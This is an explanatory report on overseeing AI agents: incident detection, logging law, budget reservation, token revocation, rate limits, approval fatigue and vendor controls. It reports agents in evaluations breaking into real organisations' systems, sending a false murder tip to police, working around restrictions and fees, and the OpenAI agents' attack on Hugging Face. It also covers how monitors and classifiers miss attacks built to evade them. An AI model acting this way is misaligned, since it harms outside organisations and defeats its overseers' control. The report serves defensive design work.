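After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It began the search on 23 July and by the next day had identified three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, so evidence of it had been available for at least 12 weeks before the search began.

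The organisations that Claude had broken into did no better. Anthropic had reached two of the three by the time it published its findings, and neither had noticed anything. In the most serious case, Claude had obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the PyPI case, the package was online for only about an hour, but 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, so even a careful daily review would have come too late to protect them.

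Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works poorly for rare events. If a reviewer checks a random fraction f of all runs and k of them are bad, the chance that the sample contains at least one bad run is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With six bad runs, a 1% sample has a 6% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample has a 47% chance. The reviewer must then recognise the problem. Sampling can estimate how often an agent makes a common mistake, but an organisation has to screen every run to find a handful of intrusions.

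An organisation also has to know where all its logs are. The July search missed a batch of runs, and a later search found a fourth incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four incidents occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner.

Anthropic disclosed further cases on 9 October in a report on unintended actions by Claude. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a false tip. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

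The police also had a record of the tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that they were unaware of it until Anthropic contacted them, then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. The spam label limited the harm, but the police had no reason to suspect that an AI agent had sent the tip. Both Anthropic and the police had records of the event for more than two months without knowing what it was.

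The report grouped the incidents into four types: exploiting basic coding flaws, submitting forms, bypassing token or fee requirements, and using short URLs to evade other limits. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. Most of the behaviour was what it calls persistence, in which Claude can't finish a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Persistence is hard to find in an ordinary access log because submitting a form is a normal action, and a reviewer would need to know the task to see that the agent should have stopped.

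Anthropic has since begun checking some tool calls before they run. For its internal cyber evaluations, it built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the test environment or unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October findings, Anthropic also cut off internet access for all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

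These cases come from tests in which agents had unusual tasks and sometimes reduced safeguards, so they don't show how often a purchasing agent would misbehave. They are better evidence about detection. A company that deleted its transcripts after 30 days would have lost the Philadelphia record six weeks before anyone looked for it.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets a minimum retention period for some logs. Article 12 requires a high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use.

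The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The deployer, which uses the system in its work, must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change these periods. When an agent runs on a hosted platform, the customer and the platform may each control part of the record, so their contract should specify which logs each must keep.

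For most high-risk systems, the Act doesn't list the fields that a log must contain, and Article 12 doesn't mention tamper evidence. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, the Act requires logs to include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

Whether an agent is covered depends on its use. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as recruitment, education, credit scoring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be covered, while the valve-purchasing agent would not. The Act also treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or is itself such a product, as some medical software is.

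These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In 2026 EU legislators postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Until then, the manufacturer keeps agent logs mostly for its own reasons and to meet any duties under its contracts and other laws.

### Reserving a budget before spending it

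An audit log can show in January that two agents overspent in December, but it can't stop them. Mobile operators faced a similar problem with prepaid phones, because a customer could use up the balance before the accounting records arrived. Bertz, Dolson and Lifshitz (2019), in *Diameter Credit-Control Application*, specify the solution for Diameter, the successor to RADIUS in mobile networks. It works in four steps:

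1. The network equipment asks a credit-control server whether the customer has enough credit for the service.
2. The server works out the cost and reserves a suitable amount, which can be money, time or data.
3. The equipment delivers the service, measures its use and reports the amount to the server, which deducts it from the account.
4. The server releases any part of the reservation that the customer did not use.

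For a long session, the equipment repeats the request each time it runs out of reserved credit. The server can give each reservation a time limit, after which the equipment must report what it has used. For a single event with a known price, the server can skip the reservation and deduct the money immediately.

As in ChainIT's Authority Protocol, the reservation stops parallel requests from spending the same money. Suppose the buyer has allowed two copies of the purchasing agent to place orders, not just draft them, from a shared £2,000 budget. If each tries to place a £1,500 order and there is no reservation, both orders could go through, at a total cost of £3,000.

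To prevent this, a budget server approves a new request for amount q only if

B − S − R ≥ q

where B is the budget, S is the amount already spent and R is the amount reserved for other requests. After approving it, the server adds q to R. It must complete the check and the addition as one operation, so that no other request can read the old value in between.

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Available |
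|---|---|---|---|
| Start | £0 | £0 | £2,000 |
| Agent A requests £1,500 | £0 | £1,500 | £500 |
| Agent B requests £1,500 and the server refuses | £0 | £1,500 | £500 |
| Agent A's order goes through at £1,450 | £1,450 | £0 | £550 |

Agent B could now place an order of up to £550.

The rest of the Diameter design addresses problems that agents would also have. A client may repeat a request after losing the reply, so Bertz and colleagues make a single component responsible for detecting duplicates. The manufacturer needs an identifier for each order so that a second attempt doesn't reserve another £1,500. Several services can draw on one credit pool, as several agents might share a department's budget. The operator decides in advance what the equipment should do if it can't contact the credit server. For agents that buy things, refusing the order is safer.

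An agent can also crash after reserving money, which would lock up that money indefinitely. A time limit on the reservation fixes this, but if the server releases the £1,500 while the order is still going through, it may approve a second order against the same money. The server should check with the purchasing system before releasing the money.

Model fees need a slightly different calculation, because nobody knows how long a model's answer will be before it writes one. Bertz and colleagues have a related case, in which the price of a service will change partway through a session, and they advise reserving enough for the worst case. Suppose a provider charges $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million tokens of output. For a call with 40,000 input tokens and a limit of 8,000 output tokens, the program would reserve

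40,000 × $5/1,000,000 + 8,000 × $25/1,000,000 = $0.40

If the model writes only 1,000 tokens, the call costs $0.225 and the program releases $0.175. But many agents with high output limits can reserve budget they'll never spend, and the server will then refuse useful work.

### Limits on what agents spend today

The limits available for agents differ in what they count and when they take effect:

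| Limit | What it counts | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of steps | Model calls in one run | Before the next step |
| Cost limit for a run | Model fees in one run | Usually after a call takes the total past the limit |
| Monthly limit on a model account | Model fees for a team or company | When the provider's running total reaches the limit |
| Limit on a payment card | Purchases with that card | When the seller requests payment |
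| Signed mandate | One purchase on agreed terms | Before payment |
| Budget server with reservations | All purchases or fees from a shared budget | Before each purchase or call |

The step and cost limits are the easiest to set up. Coding agents such as Claude Code can end an unattended run once its model fees reach a set amount. These limits are useful against an agent that keeps repeating a failed step, but they don't control what the agent buys, because the model calls needed to place a £1,500 order might cost less than £1.

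A separate limit for each run also does little to protect a shared budget. Twenty agents with a limit of £500 each can spend £10,000 between them, and an agent that can start other agents may increase the total further. A card limit covers every agent that uses the card, but it doesn't cover orders that the supplier invoices later, which is how many manufacturers pay for parts.

The purchasing system is therefore the best place to check the budget for the valve purchases, because every order goes through it however the company pays. It can reserve the money when an agent submits an order and release it if the buyer rejects the order. Diameter relies on the network equipment to report usage accurately, which is reasonable when the operator controls that equipment. But an agent shouldn't report its own spending, because a prompt injection could lead it to report too little.

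## Revocation, rate limits and approval at machine speed

A budget server can refuse an order before the money goes out, but it won't stop an agent that is copying contracts or emailing prices to suppliers. That agent keeps working until somebody notices the problem and withdraws its access.

### Actions before a stop

The number of actions that a group of agents can complete before losing access is at most

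N = a × r × (d + w + k)

where a is the number of agents, r is the number of actions each takes per second, d is the time to detect the problem, w is the time to withdraw access, and k is the remaining life of the access token. The last term matters because many services check a token's signature and expiry time without asking the issuer whether it is still valid. Nobody can recall such a token.

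Suppose an agent makes two calls a second, and its token has an hour left when the manufacturer decides to revoke it. The agent can make up to 7,200 more calls before the token expires. With a five-minute token, it can make up to 600. A person who acts every 30 seconds would make 120 calls in the hour, so the agent can make five times as many calls with the short token as the person can with the long one.

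Shorter token lifetimes reduce only the last term. If detection takes two hours and withdrawal takes ten minutes, an agent can make 22,800 calls in total with the one-hour token and still make 16,200 with the five-minute token.

The formula counts actions, so it measures harm poorly when one action can do most of the damage. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so with a single call, and no revocation would have been quick enough to prevent it.

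### Measured rates

Few measurements exist of how fast agents act in real incidents, and the most detailed come from the July attack on Hugging Face. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. That averages 163 an hour, or one every 22 seconds, which is only about a third more than the person in the example. But the agents kept going for four and a half days, including the nights and a weekend. The average also hides any bursts and leaves out actions that Hugging Face could not recover.

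OpenAI, which was running the agents, did not notice suspicious internal activity until 19 July, nearly six days after the last recovered action, and began containment the next day. Faster revocation by OpenAI would have made little difference, because the recovered activity had already ended. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company's own AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion and that the company had already revoked the affected credentials.

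Most agents work for much shorter periods without a person. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that its coding agent, Claude Code, typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. In early January, about one turn in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes. An agent making two calls a second would make 5,400 calls in 45 minutes. That rate is fast for a single agent, because the model has to write each call, but a few agents working in parallel could easily reach it.

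### Making revocation take effect sooner

The table compares ways to reduce k for an agent that makes two calls a second. The cache time, delivery time and operation limit are example settings.

| Method | Calls still possible | If the issuer is unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | Up to 7,200 | Agents work until their tokens expire |
| Five-minute token | Up to 600 | Every agent stops within five minutes |
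| Introspection, with answers cached for 30 seconds | Up to 60 | Once the cache expires, services must refuse calls or accept them unchecked |
| Introspection on every call | Only calls already under way | Services face the same choice immediately |
| Pushed signal that takes five seconds | About 10 | Revocations do not arrive and agents keep working |
| Token limited to 50 operations | Up to 50 | Agents stop after at most 50 operations |

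Short-lived tokens are the simplest option for revocation because the issuer only has to stop renewing them, as with short-lived workload credentials. However, frequent renewal adds traffic. If 500 agents each use four services, they will request 24,000 five-minute tokens an hour.

With introspection, the contract store sends the token to the authorisation server, which reports whether the token is still active and what it permits. If each check takes 10 milliseconds, a task with 5,000 calls takes 50 seconds longer. Caching the answers reduces the delay, but a revoked token then works until the cached answer expires. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes a design for delegated tokens in which each token refers to its parent and the service checks the whole chain. Revoking one token also invalidates every token delegated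 from it, but each extra delegation makes the check slower.

With pushed signals, a service does not have to keep checking whether an authorisation has changed. RADIUS offers a precedent. It originally fixed a connection's settings at login, but Change of Authorization, which the IETF published in 2008 as RFC 5176, lets the RADIUS server send a message during the session to disconnect the user or change the settings, for instance to a stricter traffic filter. The access server replies that it has made the change or that it could not.

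The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework carries comparable messages between services, including services in different organisations. Its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events such as a revoked session. Kasselman and colleagues require a service that receives such an event to enforce it "without undue delay" and to stop using cached tokens that are no longer valid. But they leave subscription optional, and a service that never subscribed will keep accepting the token. An acknowledgement proves only that the message arrived, whereas a RADIUS access server confirms that it made the change. The manufacturer can test whether a revocation worked by making a harmless call with the revoked token.

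Revocation is harder across the company's boundary. Disabling the purchasing agent at the manufacturer prevents new identity assertion grants, but access tokens the supplier has already issued stay valid until they expire, unless the supplier acts on the manufacturer's signals.

South proposes limiting how many operations a credential allows, so that a late revocation does limited damage. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026), an engineer at Okta, argues that this suits fast agents because the limit holds at any speed. Parakhin simulated an agent that performs 100 operations a second. After revocation, it completed 6,000 operations with a credential that lasted 60 seconds, 500 when a pushed revocation signal took five seconds to arrive, and 50 with a credential limited to 50 operations. Parakhin set the speed and delays in advance, so the results are mostly arithmetic. The limit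 also applies to each credential separately, so an agent with ten of them could complete 500 operations. Services that accept the same credential need a shared counter to enforce the limit.

### Sub-agents and queued work

Revoking an agent's token may not stop work that the agent has already delegated. Suppose the purchasing agent schedules an email to a supplier for 18:00 and the manufacturer revokes its access at 17:50. The mail server checked the agent's permission when it accepted the message, so it sends the email anyway. A sub-agent with its own token can also keep working. If services verify that token offline, there may be no immediate way to tell them about the revocation.

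Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, set out what the usual signs of a stop prove:

| Sign | What it proves | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The task acknowledges cancellation | The service accepted or attempted the cancellation | Sub-tasks and queued messages |
| The agent's process exits | That process has ended | Remote tasks and scheduled jobs |
| The issuer revokes the token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Tokens derived from it and operations already accepted |

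They propose withdrawing the task's authority at its source, then having every service that could still act for the task refuse late work. In the example, the mail server would check again at 18:00 whether the valve task was still authorised. Services also have to account for messages in transit, because two queues can both be empty while a message is moving between them.

Zhu and Wang withdraw one source of authority at a time instead of shutting down whole agents. If the contract reader works for two buyers and the first buyer's authority is withdrawn, it drops that buyer's task and continues the second's. In their tests, which involved no outside providers, the service accepted a late action in three runs without the check at the service and refused it in two runs with the check. If an outside service cannot prove it has stopped, the result is "indeterminate", and the manufacturer should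 assume the task may still have effects.

Revocation also can't establish whether a request that timed out was completed. Zhou and Zhang point out that revocation blocks a retry of a purchase, but the original purchase may already have gone through.

The stop controls in agent frameworks, the software libraries that run an agent's loop, have similar gaps. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks and found that none fully prevented actions after a pause, cancellation or timeout. In some cases, a tool finished its work after the framework had reported the cancellation. *Airlock* (2026) lists the CrewAI 1.15.28 framework as having time and step limits but no stop command. Khan's solution is a separate gate that refuses actions from a cancelled run. The gate added about a millisecond to each write, but it works only if every action goes through it.

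### Rate and concurrency limits

Rate limits cap how fast each agent acts, and concurrency limits cap how many agents act at once. Both work before anyone notices a problem, but limits set for people suit agents badly. Suppose the contract store holds 4,000 contracts and allows 120 reads an hour, which is plenty for a human buyer. An agent comparing 400 valve contracts would need more than three hours. If the manufacturer raises the limit to 7,200 an hour, a hijacked agent can copy the whole store in 33 minutes.

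A limit that allows bursts handles both cases better. In a common design called a token bucket (whose tokens are just counters), an agent starts with an allowance of b calls that refills at f calls an hour. In t hours it can make at most

b + f × t

calls. With b = 400 and f = 120, the agent can compare the valve contracts at full speed, but copying the whole store would take 30 hours.

Even this limit does not stop rare harmful actions. One email is enough to leak the price list, so the purchasing agent needs a separate limit of a few external emails per task. Deletions need approval even when they are rare.

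Limits on individual agents, like separate budgets, fail when many agents share the work. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Dividing the recovered actions among them gives about 25 each, too few to exceed most per-agent limits. This figure is rough because the counts of agents and actions come from separate investigations.

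A rate limit should cover everything agents do for one task, including the work of sub-agents. If an agent may start five others, and each of those may start five more, one task can have 31 agents. If each agent has a one-hour token that allows 7,200 calls, together they could make 223,200.

### Automatic stops

After the July attack, Hugging Face improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. But if the responder takes ten minutes to understand the alert and act, an agent that makes two calls a second can make another 1,200, whereas a program can suspend the agent immediately.

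Faster agents also trigger more false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags one call in a thousand would stop this agent about seven times an hour. It is better to block a single suspicious call and stop the agent only if a pattern emerges. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated check reviews each tool call. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program resumes asking the user for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Repeated blocks can be a warning because agents tend to look for another path after a refusal, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes.

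*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes suspended agents from retired ones. Suspension suits an automatic stop because staff can restore the agent after a false alarm. The paper also lists reasons to revoke an agent's access that have no close equivalent for employees, such as a change to its model or instructions, or corruption of its stored memory.

### The load on the approver

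Some actions need a person's judgement. A draft email might pass every policy check and still tell one supplier that the other two are 4% cheaper. A buyer who reads it will see what is wrong. Approval also records that a named person accepted the action. However, a person can properly consider only a limited number of requests.

An agent that takes 0.5 actions a second takes 1,800 an hour. If 2% of them need approval, the buyer receives 36 requests an hour. If the buyer spends a minute reviewing each one, that takes 36 minutes of every hour, and ten such agents would need six people who did nothing else. Spending five seconds on each request would take three minutes an hour per agent but allow little real checking.

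Requiring approval only for irreversible actions reduces the number of requests. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls made through its public API were irreversible, which would mean about 14 requests an hour for the same agent. The estimate relies on a model's classifications. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so the share may be higher for an agent that sends emails and places orders.

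### Evidence of consent fatigue

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from a controlled study in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

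The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its automated check works. Fatigue could explain the decline during sessions, but the people who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through fastest.

A similar change can happen over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code changes by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. The approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects declined over the period. But Yu and colleagues did not directly measure code quality, so some of the increase may be a reasonable response to better agents.

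As they gain experience, some users may also stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns. Supervising this way works only if the agent is slow enough for a person to follow.

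Turning off approval also carries risks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent was running with automatic approval. In 31, including some of the same 80, the approval prompt did not make the command's effect clear.

An attacker can exploit approval fatigue. NIST's *Back to the Future* draws a parallel with attacks that send login prompts to a victim's phone until the victim approves one. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested the same tactic on a simulated approver, using an agent's approval requests. The tactic always succeeded when prompts were unlimited, and 45–60% of the time when they were limited.

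In a separate simulation, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the agent asked for approval of every action, and in 62% when it never asked. These figures depend on an assumed model of fatigue, but they suggest that human approval can reduce successful attacks even when the approver is tired.

### Approval on another device

If the agent's own program displays an approval request and records the answer, a compromised program can misreport either. Kasselman and colleagues therefore do not accept a confirmation in the program's own window as sufficient authorisation. They recommend turning it into a decision by the authorisation server, for example through Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which lets the buyer respond on a separate device:

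1. The agent's program asks the authorisation server for permission to place a £1,800 order and identifies the buyer.
2. The server returns a request identifier and sends a notification to the buyer's phone.
3. The buyer signs in on the phone and approves or refuses the order.
4. The program uses the identifier to ask the server for the result, and receives either an access token or a refusal.

The purchasing system accepts the order only with that token, so the agent cannot skip the approval. The phone should show the supplier and amount from the same structured data that the server puts in the token. If it showed a description written by the model, a prompt injection could make a £1,800 order look like an £18 one. The server should also limit how many approval requests an agent can send, so that it cannot flood the phone.

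CIBA covers only requests that the agent's program starts. If the purchasing system is the first to detect that an order needs approval, it has to refuse the order and leave the program to start a CIBA request.

The program must also hold back related actions while it waits for approval. In five of the six frameworks that Khan tested, an approval request could pause one action while another from the same step went ahead. If the agent tried to place an order and email a confirmation together, the supplier could receive the email before the buyer refused the order. With real models, such leaks occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the flaw did not appear.

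### Approving a whole plan

A person can also approve a plan once instead of approving each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to security, but the difference suggests that they read plans more closely than individual requests.

For the valve purchase, the buyer could approve a plan to read the valve contracts, send a standard request for quotes to three named suppliers and draft one order of up to £2,000 by 17:00. As with Progent, the program would request approval again only if the agent needed to go beyond these limits. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping related operations and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold, so the three requests for quotes would need only one decision.

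The plan has to be specific, because permission to "contact suppliers as needed" would also cover the email that leaked the prices. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, several software practitioners described agents that stayed within the permitted workspace but did more than they were asked to do.

Another option is to screen actions automatically and involve a person only in the risky ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (May 2026) described this as the only approach claimed to offer both high security and low fatigue, and found no production use of it. Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for many users in August, comes close to this approach. Even after Anthropic strengthened the mode's classifier, it missed 7% of attacks designed to get past it in tests with the safety company Apollo Research. Anthropic recommends that people continue to review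 high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

For the valve task, the buyer would then review the plan at the start, any free-text email to a supplier after the quotes arrive, and the order at the end. With so few requests, the buyer could read each one properly.

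## Deployed platforms and current practice

A pump manufacturer would probably buy its token issuer, credential broker and policy engine rather than write them, most likely from a company whose software it already uses. Microsoft and Amazon both sell such controls. Microsoft extended the directory in which companies keep their staff accounts, so its product deals mainly with who an agent is and who is responsible for it. Amazon built a service for running agents, and its most distinctive control limits which tools an agent may call.

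### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Entra ID is Microsoft's directory and sign-in service. Its extension for AI agents, Agent ID, is now generally available, according to Microsoft.

Every agent identity comes from a blueprint, a template for agents of one type. Suppose the manufacturer creates a purchasing blueprint and makes 30 agents from it, one for each buyer. Each agent has its own identifier, but Microsoft keeps the credential on the blueprint, and each agent's software uses that credential to request access tokens. A thief with the credential could therefore probably obtain tokens for any of the 30 agents. This is still better than a shared API key, because the contract store receives a different identity for each agent. But if the manufacturer wants to prevent a theft from one group of agents from exposing another, it needs a separate blueprint for each group.

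Permissions can also be broader than one agent's task requires. An administrator can grant them to a single agent or to its blueprint, whose agents can then inherit them. Agents cannot open a consent screen, so an administrator must approve in advance any permission to act for a user. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a public tracker of changes to Microsoft's documentation, describes inheritance from the blueprint as the way to do this. Inheritance saves work when 30 agents are identical, but an agent buying valves may then hold permissions that only the steel buyers' agents need.

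Disabling a blueprint stops all its agents from authenticating. This is useful in an emergency, but it also blocks the 29 agents that did not cause the problem. A software company can publish one blueprint to many customers, so disabling it everywhere can break agents in all those customers' directories.

An agent can have a sponsor, a named person who can disable it. Only an owner or an administrator can re-enable it, so the sponsor can act quickly without having much power. If the sponsor leaves the company, an automated workflow can transfer the role to someone else. Microsoft is previewing a policy for unused agents, which notifies the owner after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. The policy would miss a forgotten agent that still runs every night, because that agent would never count as inactive.

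Administrators can also set sign-in rules, which Microsoft calls Conditional Access, for instance to block agents that Microsoft rates as high-risk. But a rule aimed at agent identities does not apply when an agent acts on behalf of a signed-in user, because the user is the subject of the token. The purchasing agent acts on behalf of the buyer, so the rules for the buyer would apply, and the manufacturer's rule against high-risk agents would not stop it.

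Identifying agents in Microsoft's logs also takes extra work. Microsoft describes an `agentType` field that marks audit events involving agents, but its FAQ tells administrators that audit logs do not distinguish agents by default and that they should look up each object's type. One of these pages may be out of date. *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic*, also from Microsoft, explains that even with the field, security teams have to update their alerts because existing rules do not recognise the new values. The FAQ adds that the separate log of calls to Microsoft Graph, the interface to a company's email and files, records agents as ordinary applications. Investigators have to match those entries with the sign-in log to find the agents.

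Microsoft offers a proxy for outbound traffic from agents built with Copilot Studio, its agent-building tool. The proxy can filter websites, block known malicious destinations and control file transfers, but an administrator must first turn on forwarding to it. Until then, Microsoft warns, these agents are "unmonitored network actors with unrestricted outbound access".

The proxy's rules apply to the whole company, so the manufacturer could not use them to limit the purchasing agent to three suppliers while letting a research agent read the wider web.

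### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AgentCore runs agents built with any model or framework. It became generally available on 13 October 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2025).

AWS's *Features of AgentCore Identity* describes a central directory in which each agent has a unique identity, and a token vault that stores OAuth tokens and API keys. The vault releases these credentials only to authorised agents that prove their workload identity. It checks every request, even from inside the same trust domain, to protect users' data from faulty or malicious agent code.

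AWS supplies code that fetches a credential from the vault and passes it to the part of the agent's program that needs it. This keeps the credential out of the program's source code and configuration files, and the developer can also keep it out of the model's input. But the program holds the credential while it makes the call, so this is less secure than having a broker make the call.

One method AWS supports is an "impersonation flow", in which the agent uses credentials that someone has given it. AWS says this maintains audit trails. AWS's own logs may show which agent made the request, but an outside service that receives only a user's credential cannot identify the agent. AWS added on-behalf-of token exchange in April 2026 (*Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*). Customers can use it for delegation if the authorisation server issues tokens that name both the user and the agent.

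AgentCore's policy service is closer to the per-call checks that the valve task needs. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A security team writes a rule in ordinary language, and software converts it into Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language.
2. The team stores the rule in a policy engine and attaches the engine to a gateway between the agents and their tools.
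3. The gateway intercepts each tool request, evaluates it against the rules and allows or refuses it.

The rules can check a call's inputs as well as the choice of tool, so the manufacturer could limit draft orders to £2,000 and three named suppliers. Because the rules sit outside the agent's code, a developer's mistake or an injected instruction can't easily change them. The conversion from ordinary language to Cedar needs checking, because "orders up to £2,000" could mean each order or the total, with or without tax. Someone who understands the purchasing rules should read the Cedar version and test it with an order for £2,001.

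In June 2026 AWS added content checks to the same service. They scan the input and output of each call through the gateway for prompt injection and sensitive data, according to *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). Like the rules, the checks cover only calls that reach the gateway, so an agent that can run scripts also needs network restrictions to prevent a script from contacting a tool directly.

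### The platforms compared

| | Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Amazon Bedrock AgentCore |
|---|---|---|
| Identity issued | One per agent, made from a blueprint; generally available | One per agent, in a central directory; generally available |
| Who holds the credential | The blueprint holds the credential used to request tokens | A token vault holds credentials for other services |
| Unit of permission | API permissions for an agent or a blueprint, plus sign-in rules | A tool call and its inputs; generally available since March 2026 |
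| What the logs contain | Sign-ins and directory changes | Steps in an agent's run and uses of its identity |
| External access | Proxy for Copilot Studio agents, off until an administrator enables it; preview status unclear | Gateway for tools; private network connections since April 2026 |
| Keeping track of agents | Sponsors; lifecycle policies in preview | Registry, in preview as of April 2026 |

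The entry is unclear because Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent. One page presents the outbound proxy as an ordinary feature, but Microsoft elsewhere describes it as a prerelease feature. A company that needs contractual support for the proxy should confirm its release status before relying on it.

A company can combine the two platforms, since Microsoft publishes instructions for giving an Entra identity to an agent on Amazon's service. Amazon's gateway could then enforce the £2,000 limit, and Microsoft's directory could record who sponsors the agent.

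AWS is also previewing a payment service, built with Coinbase and Stripe, for agents that pay for web content, tools and other online services. It includes spending controls. A valve order that the supplier invoices a month later would still need a check in the purchasing system.

### What organisations do

Product documentation describes the features a company can turn on, but there is less evidence about which ones companies have turned on, and some of it comes from vendors. For example, the survey in which nearly half of organisations ran agents on shared keys came from Gravitee, which sells access management. The survey also counts organisations rather than agents, so a company with one careless experiment counts as much as one with a thousand agents in production.

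NIST has less commercial interest in the answer, but its evidence is qualitative. Its post *Back to the Future*, by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, draws on public comments and conversations with people who build and use agents. NIST reports, without a percentage, that people giving their own personal or work credentials to agents "has quickly become a common pattern".

Microsoft's migration programme suggests that enough Copilot Studio agents lacked an Agent ID identity to justify the effort of moving them. On 24 August 2026 the company began rolling out a tool that lets customers move existing agents to Agent ID, and in September it began moving agents automatically. Previously, customers had to recreate an agent to give it one of these identities, which gave busy departments a good reason to leave working agents unchanged.

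The automatic migration should quickly raise the share of agents with their own identity. This will improve logging and revocation, but an agent can have its own identity without anyone having reviewed what it can do. A survey that asks only about identities therefore wouldn't measure how many agents have been reviewed.

Excess permissions are easier to measure in products than in companies. Zhu and colleagues found six ChatGPT and Claude connectors that requested more permissions than their functions needed, and anyone can repeat that comparison. Inside a company, a researcher would need to know which permissions each agent holds and which ones it used. The platform companies are well placed to publish figures such as the number of active agents with no sponsor, or the share of granted permissions that agents used in the past 90 days.

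### The NCCoE project

The main US effort to turn standards into practical instructions is at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products. In February 2026 Booth and colleagues published a concept paper for a project on agent identity and authorisation, and invited comments from 5 February to 2 April.

Much of the paper consists of questions about what information an agent's identity should contain and whether that identity should last for one task or longer. Others concern how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, how an agent might convey what it intends to do, and how to tie its actions to a person's approval.

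Most of the standards under consideration are familiar from existing systems: OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and the Model Context Protocol. The list also includes SCIM, which companies use to create and remove accounts across many applications, and Next Generation Access Control, which represents users, resources and policies as a graph. SCIM may be one of the more useful standards because retiring an agent can mean removing its accounts from a dozen applications, which SCIM can automate.

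Booth and colleagues suggest three uses the project could demonstrate: agents that help staff with everyday work, agents that analyse or respond to security problems, and agents that develop and deploy software. The first phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources. The project could therefore help the manufacturer manage its own purchasing agent, but not work out how to admit an agent from a supplier it has never dealt with.

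The concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session on 10 November. One came from SpruceID, a company that builds identity software, whose *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) draw on its experience of designing such systems for regulated settings. Industry coalitions commented on NIST's separate request for information on agent security, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes their comments as reflecting the perspective of companies that implement and secure agents. Such companies know where deployments go wrong, but they also have products to promote. The number of responses shows strong interest but is little evidence of how common any practice is.

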